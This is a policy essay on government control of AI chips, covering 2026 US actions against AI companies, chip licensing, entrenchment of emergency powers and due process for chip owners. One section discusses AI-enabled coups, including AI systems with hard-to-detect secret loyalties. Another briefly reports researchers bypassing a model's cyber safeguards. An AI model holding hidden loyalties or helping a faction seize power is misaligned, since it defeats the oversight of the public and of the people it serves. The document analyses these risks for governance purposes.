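### US government actions against AI companies in 2026

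The Trump administration acted against Anthropic twice in 2026. Both actions show how officials use discretionary power over a single AI company and how long courts take to respond, though neither involved chips.

In the earlier dispute, over a military contract, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, after the talks failed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Officials had never applied that label to an American business.

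According to S&P Global, the Pentagon's reason was that it would not let a private company dictate how the government uses tools in a national security emergency. Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic's attempt to restrict the military had made the company untrustworthy, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked the measures on March 26. In August she ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. But the Pentagon had also relied on a second law, under which challenges go to a different court. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one, though Lin's ruling remained in effect. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions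 and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group, explains that the appeals judges deferred to the department on national security and decided that the law covers "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage. If a chip licensing law had similar wording, an authority could refuse a company a license because of restrictions the company openly places on its own product, and a court might not require proof of bad intent.

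The second action was the temporary ban on Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary on June 11. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials. On June 12, the Commerce Department required government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or its more capable sibling Mythos 5. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

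The two sides disagree about what led to the order. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call had come with a 90-minute deadline and no details.

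Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the government's letter did not specify the security concern. The company says the technique at issue exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It adds that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

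The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic made three commitments in return. It would search for security problems and deal with them, tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and contribute to standards for later models.

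OpenAI faced a milder restriction that more closely resembled a discretionary license. On June 26 it limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI said this should not become the norm.

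Lin's ruling is the best evidence of a faction using a security power as punishment, though the appeals court found the department's security judgment sufficient. The June order is much weaker evidence, because officials had a specific complaint from outside the government, restricted a competitor as well, and lifted the controls once Anthropic had made commitments. But they gave no detailed reasons in writing, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the order was a security measure or a continuation of the earlier feud. A person familiar with the order told Axios that it was "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. If so, officials would have influence even over companies they never act against.

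Anthropic took both models offline less than five hours after receiving the letter. A 90-day chip license would have worked far more slowly, so a government that can impose legal penalties on a compliant company doesn't need locks on chips. Locks would matter more if the company refused to obey, or if police or courts refused to enforce the order.

### Where chips fit in an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Dictators today depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. These people can refuse, but an AI workforce could replace them. The analysis concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. According to Forethought's summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*,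 the people most likely to attempt such a coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects.

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors:

- Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

Chip control mainly affects exclusive access. The report divides exclusive access into concentration between AI projects, where one gets far ahead of the rest, and concentration within a leading project, where a few people keep its best systems to themselves.

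Withholding licenses could concentrate computing power in one AI project without any technical breakthrough. Suppose the president's favored company has 30% of a country's advanced chips. If the government lets the licenses lapse on half the country's chips, all of them owned by rivals, the favored company has 60% of those still working. Secretly exempting the company from a training cap would have a similar effect, since everyone else would be obeying the cap.

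Chip control could also concentrate power within a project, if a ruleset let only a few named officials run the strongest models. It has less effect on models' loyalty, because a chip that counts operations can't make a model loyal. But if chips ran only approved models, whoever approved them could require everyone to use models loyal to the government.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their strongest systems with several outside parties and audit those systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A single license key would undermine the protection of having several providers, because an army with three AI suppliers could lose all of them at once if one office licensed all their chips.

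A ruleset on the same hardware could also reduce this risk by blocking the release of a newly trained model until independent auditors had tested it for secret loyalties. The rule's value would depend on who appointed the auditors and whether the chip's owner could get an exemption.

### One license key a month before an election

Suppose every advanced AI chip in a country needs an operating license, and only the government can issue one. The government faces a close election in 30 days. The opposition uses a cloud company's models to write advertisements and answer voters' questions, and the country's largest independent news site depends on the same company. The government is willing to bend the law but would rather not send in the police.

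How much the government could do depends first on how long licenses last. With 90-day licenses renewed after 45 days, if the government refuses a renewal today, the cloud company's chips keep working until two weeks after the vote. With one-week licenses renewed daily, they stop within seven days, with more than three weeks of the campaign left. Under either schedule, the government can quietly warn the company that its next renewal is in doubt. If the company expects the government to win, it may drop the opposition as a customer even though no chip has locked.

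The government could also exempt its own contractor from the training cap. A month is probably too short to train a new frontier model from scratch, but long enough to adapt an existing one for political persuasion.

A court or legislature could act as a second signer. If every license needs both signatures, the government can still refuse, and now the second signer can too. If either signature is enough, the second signer can license the opposition's supplier when the government refuses, but the government can sign exemptions by itself. The better arrangement lets either signer issue ordinary licenses but requires both signatures for exemptions and new rules.

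The government could then still refuse the license and hope that the court acts slowly. Lin blocked the Anthropic designation 23 days after Hegseth made it, which is fast for a court. At that speed, a cloud company with one-week licenses would be offline for about 16 days before the court acted, and the election would be a week away. The court could prevent this by granting a temporary license as soon as a company complained. But if its judges deferred on national security as the appeals court did, the government would only have to call the company a threat. A legislature controlled by the governing party would add no independent check.

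A foreign government that shares signing power over chip rules is harder to intimidate than a domestic judge. If it can issue ordinary licenses, it can keep the opposition's AI supplier running when the home government tries to cut it off. But it can also choose which party's supplier to rescue, so the home government would call this foreign interference and might be right. A foreign veto over exemptions from the training cap is more useful, because a rival state has its own reasons to stop a secret training run above the cap. It has much less reason to care whether a news site in another country can use AI.

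**Public rules.** If the government must publish its rules and chips accept only licenses recorded in a public log, the government can no longer issue secret exemptions. Refusals are harder to expose because they leave no license to record, so the log would also need to list every application and the date of the decision. Even then, the government could publish a neutral-looking rule requiring a new security certificate from any company that serves political campaigns, and take six weeks to issue the certificate. Everyone could see this, but voters and courts would have only a month to respond.

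**A baseline ruleset** limits denial more than any of the other changes. A campaign mostly needs to run finished models, so an opposition party with its own small cluster could carry on without a license. The cloud company could do the same with models that authorities had irrevocably approved. The government could still refuse to approve new models, which would leave the opposition with older ones. The baseline does not restrict exemptions, because it guarantees everyone a minimum but doesn't stop the government's contractor from getting more.

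With all four changes in place, the government could still cut the data center's electricity, seize its servers or threaten its owners with prosecution. Governments already have these powers, but to use them officials have to give orders to police officers and technicians, who may refuse or talk to reporters, whereas a single office can withhold a license by doing nothing. The chips add to the danger mainly by removing the need for other people's cooperation, which is also what makes AI-enabled coups possible.

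### The case that shared control prevents a seizure of power

Supporters of Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, think chip control could make a seizure of power less likely. Scott Alexander makes this argument at length on Astral Codex Ten.

He thinks that without a deal, if AI does not escape human control, one company will probably win the race to build it. That company might become powerful enough to take over the world, or it might only dominate the economy as Google dominates search, with its AI earning most of what people now earn by working. At some point its government would step in. The government might gradually merge with the company or seize it, or the company might overthrow the government. Ordinary people would have little say in any of these outcomes.

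Plan A proposes that legitimate governments, including Congress as well as the president, control the speed of AI progress. A ceiling on all developers' AI capabilities would rise gradually over a decade. Companies would have to publish the research behind their models, though not the models themselves, so that any company with enough computing power could build a comparable AI. Countries that joined would get a share of the chips. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power.

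No company could then get far enough ahead to take power. Data centers would report their training runs to a public database, so no company could develop superintelligence in secret. The slower pace would also give legislatures time to write rules protecting their own authority before the next generation of AI arrived. If a leader tried to break out of the deal, the other country could halt the chips.

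Alexander admits that nobody knows whether this would work, but thinks critics compare Plan A with an imaginary alternative that has no drawbacks. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the absence of chip rules as neutral. Davidson and colleagues also consider leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup, and the government would struggle to stop one without some control over computing.

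The argument is stronger for the balance between countries than within them. Ten companies in three to six countries would mean only about two or three in each. Alexander himself notes that foreign companies nearly always comply when the United States tells them to block American users. If a government blocked foreign AI, its citizens would depend on two or three domestic companies, and the same government could license the chips of all of them.

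The mutual halt has a similar gap because it only deters countries from training an AI above the agreed ceiling. A president who used licenses to weaken the opposition, but kept every training run below the ceiling, would not break any rule that China had a reason to enforce. A rival government might even prefer that president to the alternative.

### The objection that control could become permanent

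Critics reply that a strict regime over the world's computing power would be dangerous whatever its purpose, because whoever controlled it would have sweeping powers over an extremely valuable resource. Setting it up while democracies are weakening would be especially risky. A leader who wanted to stay in power could use the regime to do so, and advanced AI might make that leader's rule impossible to overturn. Some critics think the resulting future could be worse than human extinction.

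They also reject the comparison with uranium, which governments have controlled for decades without becoming dictatorships. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can monitor the power plants without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have countless uses, and there is no known way to detect the few dangerous ones without intruding on the rest. Most of this criticism does not apply to a simple cap on training runs, which requires only a count of operations, but it does apply to discretionary licenses and limits on customers.

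The worry about permanence is plausible because a governing party could use its control over chip licenses to stay in office. A party with an even chance of winning each election has about a 3% chance of winning five in a row. If control over chip licenses raised its chance to 90% each time, its chance of winning five in a row would be 59%. That would be a very large advantage, and ordinary licensing powers have not usually produced one. Chip licenses could have a larger effect because they control machines that might write most political messages or do much of the government's work.

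Chip rules can therefore raise or lower the overall risk of a seizure of power. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unrestricted race ends with a company or leader taking power illegitimately, and that chip rules would halve it. If the rules add a 2% chance that the government administering them uses them to seize power, the total falls to about 7%. If they add 8%, it rises to about 13%. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and the risk from the government could change while the chips are in use, since a government that adopts the rules in good faith may pass control of them to a successor that would misuse them.

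## How long temporary control powers last

A government that inherits chip rules may be unable to remove them even if it wants to. A power is entrenched when it has become hard to remove even after its original reason is gone. A long-lasting power is not necessarily entrenched, because the reason for it may have lasted just as long. A cap on AI training still in force in 2045, for example, would be entrenched if the danger that justified it had passed but the cap remained hard to remove.

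A control power can outlast the reason it was created because the statute or treaty stays in force (legal persistence) or because devices keep enforcing a rule regardless of the law (technical persistence). In the 1990s, American export law led software companies to include deliberately weak encryption in products they sold abroad. The government relaxed the law in 2000, but the weak option stayed in many browsers and web servers. In March 2015, researchers announced FREAK, an attack that could make up-to-date browsers use it.

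Temporary controls could be harder to end on AI chips, because repealing the law behind a chip's ruleset does not change the ruleset itself. Someone would still have to sign an update that lifts the rule. If the licensing office closed without doing so, the chips would lock.

### National emergencies in the United States

American presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies, which provide the longest available record of powers that expire unless renewed. According to Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025), a declaration gives the president access to special powers in 137 provisions of other laws. These include powers to freeze assets and take over communications facilities.

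Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because old emergency declarations had piled up. Becky Little writes on History.com that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including one from the banking crisis of 1933. Under the new law, an emergency would end after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could also end one at any time by simple majorities, without the president's signature, and had to consider doing so every six months.

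These safeguards turned out to be weak. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto. Diamond's *One Emergency After Another* (2026) explains that ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, and he vetoed both resolutions. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the US government watchdog POGO, counts only one emergency that Congress has effectively ended, the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* (2025) reports that Congress has basically never held the six-monthly votes.

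The number of U.S. national emergencies in force has grown. The Congressional Research Service found at least 30 in February 2019 (Federation of American Scientists, 2019), and The Preamble counted 48 in the summer of 2025. President Carter declared the oldest, over Iran, in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. President Trump renewed it on November 3, 2026, for its 48th year. According to the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), he did so because relations with Iran are not yet normal and the two countries are still carrying out the January 1981 agreements, which ended the hostage crisis. In September, Trump also renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

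Export controls, which now cover AI chips, depended on a declared emergency for 17 years. When the export control statute lapsed in August 2001, President Bush declared an emergency to keep the regulations in force. Congress passed a permanent statute in 2018. However, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list kept by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, shows that the emergency was renewed again in August 2025.

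Most of the oldest emergencies did end, however. The Brennan Center lists 29 that presidents declared between 1979 and 2000, and 23 of them are over, including one that no president renewed. Later declarations absorbed or replaced at least seven of the 23, so at most 16 ended outright. Of the 17 that presidents declared from 2001 to 2010, ten were still in effect in June 2026.

Nearly all the long-lived emergencies support economic sanctions. Goitein explains that presidents have treated the 1977 law on emergency economic powers as a general authority for sanctions, and that Congress has largely accepted this. Many of the sanctioned governments are also still hostile, so the record is weaker evidence of abuse than it first appears. But it is good evidence that presidents renew emergencies when renewal takes one short notice a year and ending them means giving up leverage over a foreign government.

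In January 2017, President Obama extended a separate Iran emergency, declared in 1995, unusually early. President Trump did not issue the next extension until March 2018, by which time the emergency had technically lapsed for two months. The lapse had no visible effect on the sanctions, whereas a chip that missed its renewal by two months would have locked.

### Sunset clauses in surveillance law

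A sunset clause sets a date on which a law ends unless the legislature renews it. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after September 11, included one for 16 new surveillance powers. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It kept extending the other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, along with a third power added in 2004. All three lapsed in March 2020, after Congress failed to agree on terms.

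A later power, Section 702, has lasted longer. It lets the National Security Agency (NSA) collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal also widened the range of companies that must cooperate.

Sunset dates seldom ended a power, but one helped end the bulk collection of phone records. The NSA had gathered records of Americans' calls (who called whom, when and for how long) since 2001, and since 2006 it had relied on the business-records power to do so. The public learned of the program in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In January 2014 a government privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference in an investigation of a threat to the United States. A federal appeals court ruled in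 May 2015 that the law did not authorize the program.

The business-records power was due to expire on June 1, 2015, and its supporters could not renew it without votes from opponents of bulk collection. Congress let it lapse for a day, then restored it in a law that ended bulk collection in November of that year. Without the deadline, opponents would have needed a majority to pass a new law, and perhaps enough votes to override a veto.

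### The ratchet thesis and the evidence from other countries

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not back to where it would otherwise have been. This is known as the ratchet thesis. Higgs thought the most lasting change was in what people accepted, because a crisis gets them used to powers they would once have refused. Laws passed for one crisis also remain available in later ones. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for the war against Germany in 1917, and in March 1933 President Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country.

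Higgs traced the history of one country, the United States, from the depression of the 1890s onward. This method works well for showing how a wartime agency becomes the model for a peacetime one, but it cannot establish how much the US government would have grown without the crises, since governments in most rich countries also grew in quiet years. Higgs also included an exception, the 1890s depression, when the government largely refused demands to expand.

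In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if four democracies in a hundred would decline in an ordinary year, seven would decline under an emergency.

The result does not prove that emergencies cause the decline. A war or an economic collapse can damage a democracy directly and also lead its government to declare an emergency. Leaders who already intend to dismantle a democracy may be quicker to declare an emergency.

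Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt partly avoided this problem in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) by studying natural disasters, whose timing no government chooses. About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. Where those provisions gave the executive more advantages, more people died in disasters of the same severity. Where it was easier to declare an emergency, basic rights suffered more. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But constitutions aren't assigned at random, and countries that give their leaders strong emergency powers may also have weaker public services.

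These two studies are relevant to what a government does with emergency powers while they are in force, but neither measured how long the powers last, which is the central issue for chip rules. A state of emergency also usually covers far more than one industry's computers.

### Two more controls that ended

Besides the phone-records program, two technology controls are useful comparisons. From 1950, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to restrict sales of advanced technology to communist countries. CoCom had 17 members by the end, and any of them could block an exception to the restrictions. It closed in March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

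The Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, designed by the NSA, for encrypted telephones in April 1993. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought the phones, and the plan had failed by 1996.

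| Control | In use | What removed its support | What outlasted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1950–1994 | The enemy collapsed, and members wanted to sell to Russia | A looser agreement from 1996, without vetoes over other members' sales |
| Bulk phone records | 2001–2015 | A leak, a court ruling, no proven benefit and a sunset date | A narrower program, which the NSA later shut down |
| Clipper chip | 1993 to about 1996 | Buyers could choose other products | Almost nothing |

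The people burdened by these controls could act on their objections. CoCom's members could refuse to continue it, though it lasted 44 years because the reason for it lasted that long. Phone buyers could choose phones without the Clipper chip, and opponents of bulk collection had votes that the other side needed. The controls were also easy to stop. Phones kept working when the NSA stopped collecting records, for example. Clipper ended fastest because few phones contained the chip, so the government had little to protect and owners had little to replace.

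These three cases were chosen because the controls ended, so they cannot show how often controls end. They do suggest that a chip rule is easiest to abandon before many governed chips are in use. After that, owners cannot switch to another product without buying new hardware, and a decision to stop signing would lock their chips rather than free them.

### Repeal when every approver must agree

Lifting a rule on a chip requires a new ruleset. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, every approver must sign a new ruleset, so any one of them can block a repeal. If each of five approvers independently has an 80% chance of wanting a rule gone, there is a 33% chance that all five do and a 94% chance that at least three do.

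After the repeal fails, the outcome depends on what the chips do when the rule expires. If they lock, the four governments that want to drop the rule can refuse to extend it, but their own chips will then stop working too. They will almost certainly keep extending it, so the rule will stay in force, as the fifth government wants.

| What a chip does when its ruleset expires | Effect when four of five approvers want a rule gone |
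|---|---|
| Locks | The four keep extending the rule to keep their chips running |
| Falls back to a fixed minimum of permitted work | The four can drop the rule, but give up their largest training runs |
| Runs without any rules | The rule ends as soon as the four stop extending it |

An expiry date that locks chips puts pressure on everyone to renew, unlike a sunset clause in a law. Governments that want rules to end by default would have to choose the arrangement in the last row, where chips run freely at expiry. But then any three of the five could free all the chips by refusing to extend, and an owner could escape every rule by blocking renewals from reaching the chip until the old ruleset expired.

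The approvers could instead make it easier to repeal a rule than to adopt one, for example by requiring only three of five signatures for a repeal. But a thief who stole three keys could then lift the rule. The approvers would also have to define what counts as a repeal, because loosening a rule for one country's chips can put other countries at a disadvantage.

### How fast governed chips lose their share

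Even a rule that nobody can repeal will cover a shrinking share of AI computing power if factories stop making chips that enforce it. For example, if all of today's AI chips are governed, all new ones are ungoverned, and total computing power doubles each year, the governed share falls to a half after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three.

Actual growth has been faster than that. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

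| Yearly growth in computing power | Governed share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 71% | 36% | 19% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 12.5% | 3% |
| 2.3-fold | 43% | 8% | 1.6% |

These figures assume that no governed chip wears out, so the governed share would actually fall faster. They also assume that the factories switch completely to ungoverned chips. If only half of new computing power were ungoverned, the governed share after three years of doubling would be 56%, and it would never fall below 50%.

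The falling share limits the approvers' power over the industry, but it doesn't help a particular owner much. A university that had spent its budget on governed chips would still have to obey the rules or buy new chips. A large company that replaces its chips often would be free of the rules much sooner.

The same arithmetic applies to unrestricted chips. Aarne and Petrie note that almost all the world's computing power would be unrestricted when governed chips first went on sale. If factories then made only governed chips, the unrestricted share would shrink at the rates in the table. Whoever decides what the factories make can therefore change which rules apply to most of the world's AI computing within a few years, whether by adding restrictions or removing them. A chip regime would be entrenched if it kept control of the factories.

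Controlling chip factories would be a good way to hold power because there are so few of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Inspectors would track new chips through the concentrated supply chain, and member states would restrict exports of the machinery and materials for making them. The halt relies mainly on tracking and inspection, so it doesn't need locks on the chips.

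Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades". It would end when people were judged able to build such AI safely, not on a fixed date, and the United States and China would at first be the only members of the council governing it. The thresholds could change after the agreement took effect, and better training methods would create pressure to lower them, since the same number of operations produces a more capable model every year. The agreement would also prohibit research that endangers its own verification. If officials read that broadly, it might cover new ways of making chips outside the tracked factories, which would remove one of the main ways out of the controls.

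Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some paths to authoritarian rule, but think the risk is smaller than on the current course. Someone who believes that a race to superhuman AI would probably kill everyone has good reason to want a halt that is hard to end early, even though critics call some of that difficulty entrenchment. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely the catastrophe is and whether governments would admit when the danger had passed.

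### End dates and rules that may only loosen

A rule can have its own end date, separate from the expiry date of the ruleset that contains it. The approvers could write into the firmware that the cap on training ends on January 1, 2032, while the ruleset still has to be renewed every three months. A majority could renew the ruleset, but changing the cap's end date would count as a new rule and need every approver's signature. The requirement for consensus, which normally protects an old rule from repeal, would then make the cap harder to keep.

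POGO recommends a similar reversal for U.S. national emergencies, under which they would end after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue them. The Preamble reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill to do this in 2024, but the full House never voted on it.

A rule with an end date may lapse while it is still needed. Suppose a cap on the size of training runs continues only if all five approvers agree to keep it. If each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the cap has a 41% chance of ending on schedule, however dangerous AI has become by then. Developers could also stockpile data and chips before the end date, then all start very large training runs in the same week. Raising the cap tenfold each year instead would avoid this rush but give approvers less time to notice a problem at each step.

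Another remedy is the ratchet that Aarne and Petrie describe, which works in the opposite direction from Higgs's. Owners can refuse any update, so rules only loosen. Nobody could use the chips to impose a new customer list or reporting requirement after the sale.

This kind of ratchet keeps a rule from expanding but does not make it expire. The original rule stays on the chip until the approvers sign a looser one, and any approver with a veto can block that. Designers would have to add an end date to get both protections.

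The approvers also could not add a restriction or a licensing system if a new danger appeared, or force owners to install a fix for a loophole. Approvers who knew this would want to start with very strict rules. Aarne and Petrie describe how that might happen after a major AI accident. Governments would ban all computing jobs above a moderate size, pause frontier research, and send the first governed chips to data centers that ran only approved models. They would then add exceptions as evidence of safety came in.

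Even a limit that is strict at first might not stay strict. Suppose the permanent limit is 10^25 operations and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. Three years later, a training run at the limit would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 operations at the start, and the approvers could not lower the limit on chips already sold.

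## Notice, reasons and appeal for people affected by a rule change

A rule that ends in 2032 is no help to a company whose chips lock this week. The company needs to find out why they locked and to put its case to someone who can restore them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from a Washington research center, describes a 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act that would prohibit features able to disable a chip "without due process". Due process means that a government must use fair procedures when it takes away something important, such as a person's property. For a chip owner it has six parts:

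- Notice: the owner learns what is about to change, early enough to respond.
- Reasons: the owner learns which rule and which facts led to the decision.
- A hearing: the owner can dispute those facts, in writing or in person.
- An impartial judge: whoever decides has no stake in the result.
- A timely decision: the answer comes while it still matters.
- A remedy: someone restores the license, or pays for the lost time.

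### Who has a right to be heard

Chip owners have the strongest claim to notice, reasons and appeal, because they lose the use of their own property. In the United States, their claim also depends on where they are. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020, in a case about AIDS funding, that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. An American company with chips in Texas could demand a hearing from a US licensing office, while a Malaysian company with identical chips in Johor might get only the process provided by the export rules.

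Cloud customers would lose access to AI just as suddenly, but in law they would only have lost a supplier. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that residents of a nursing home had no constitutional right to a hearing before the home lost its government funding, because the decision affected them only indirectly, even if they had to move. A hospital that rents computing from a company whose license the government has refused would probably be in the same position.

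Foreign states have even less protection. In a 2002 case against Libya, a federal appeals court held that the due process clause does not protect foreign states because they are not "persons." A state that wants notice of new chip rules has to bargain for it in a treaty.

### A rule for everyone and a refusal for one owner

American law separates general rules from decisions about particular people. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Denver landowners could argue in person against a tax for paving their street, because each owner's share depended on facts about that owner's land. In 1915 it ruled that nobody was entitled to a hearing when Colorado raised the valuation of all the taxable property in Denver, because too many people were affected for each to have a direct say, and they could use their votes instead.

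Lowering the training cap on every chip resembles the 1915 case, and refusing one owner's license resembles the 1908 case.

| Part | Lower cap for every chip | License refused to one owner |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Publish the draft code weeks ahead | Warn the owner before the old license runs out |
| Reasons | One public explanation, with replies to the main objections | The specific facts about this owner |
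| Hearing | Written comments from anyone | A chance to rebut those facts |
| Impartial judge | A court that checks whether the approvers had the authority | Someone independent of the licensing office |
| Timely decision | Before the rule takes effect | Within days |
| Remedy | A corrected ruleset for all chips | A temporary license |

Some general rules affect very few people. If only four companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, a cap at that level is a decision about those four, and approvers could set the cap to target one of them. A court would probably still call it a general rule. A fair procedure would individually notify any company whose current training run exceeds the new cap and give it a chance to reply.

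### The three-factor test and a blocked training run

American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed with a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he had recovered, and they stopped the payments. He argued that they should have held a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors:

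1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that his benefits did not depend on financial need, that doctors' reports were fairly reliable evidence, and that he would receive all the missed payments if he won later. At the time, a final decision after a hearing took more than a year. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the family had meanwhile lost its home and furniture, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

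Suppose a guarantee processor blocks a training run on 10,000 chips because its count has reached the cap, and the developer says the count is wrong. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the developer loses $480,000 a day (10,000 × $2 × 24), or $14.4 million over a 30-day appeal. The loss is smaller if the rule blocks only that run and the owner can rent the chips out for other work.

The risk of a mistake depends on what the two sides disagree about. A disputed count is like the medical reports in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, because an expert can check the processor's logs and an oral hearing would add little. But if a refusal is based on a police tip that the company is a front for smugglers, the outcome depends on whether someone is lying. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before cutting off welfare payments to people with almost no other income, partly because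 welfare decisions often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

The government's interest is large here because nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. Suppose one block in ten is a mistake. If runs stay blocked until the hearing, wrongly blocked developers lose $1.44 million per block, averaged over all blocks. If runs continue until the hearing, these developers lose nothing, but the public bears the risk. For a harm worth $10 billion, blocking first is cheaper if the chance that the run would cause it in the 30 days before the hearing exceeds 0.0144%, or about one in 7,000. These inputs are guesses, but the result would hold even if they changed a lot. The test therefore favors blocking first and holding a quick hearing afterwards, at least for training runs near the frontier.

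The same arithmetic gives small users little protection. A news site with eight chips loses $384 a day when they lock, which would justify almost no procedure if only money counted. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objected that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the values that due process protects. For example, the rental price of eight chips leaves out the harm of a government having the power to silence a critic.

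### Rules that programmers change by accident

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued that software undermines the distinction between general rules and individual decisions. A program that decides benefit claims applies the rules to each person, but whoever writes the program also changes the rules when translating them into code. Nobody votes on these changes or invites public comment on them.

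The main example in *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) is Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, and it made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule refused health coverage to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in any law. The state took two years to correct it, even after newspapers had reported the problem. Caseworkers reviewed the computer's decisions, but this helped little because people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a fault. Some caseworkers entered false data to get around the errors.

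A reproducible build would not prevent such mistakes on AI chips, because the published code itself may differ from what the approvers agreed.

Citron also found a weakness in the three-factor test. Finding out why a program made a mistake has a high fixed cost, while the benefit is spread over everyone the mistake affects. Suppose an expert would charge $500,000 to examine a guarantee processor's code, and a small laboratory lost $50,000 when its chips locked. The laboratory's loss does not justify the expense. But if the same fault cost 1,000 laboratories that much each, the total loss would be $50 million, and one examination could end it. A fair procedure would let owners with the same complaint appeal together.

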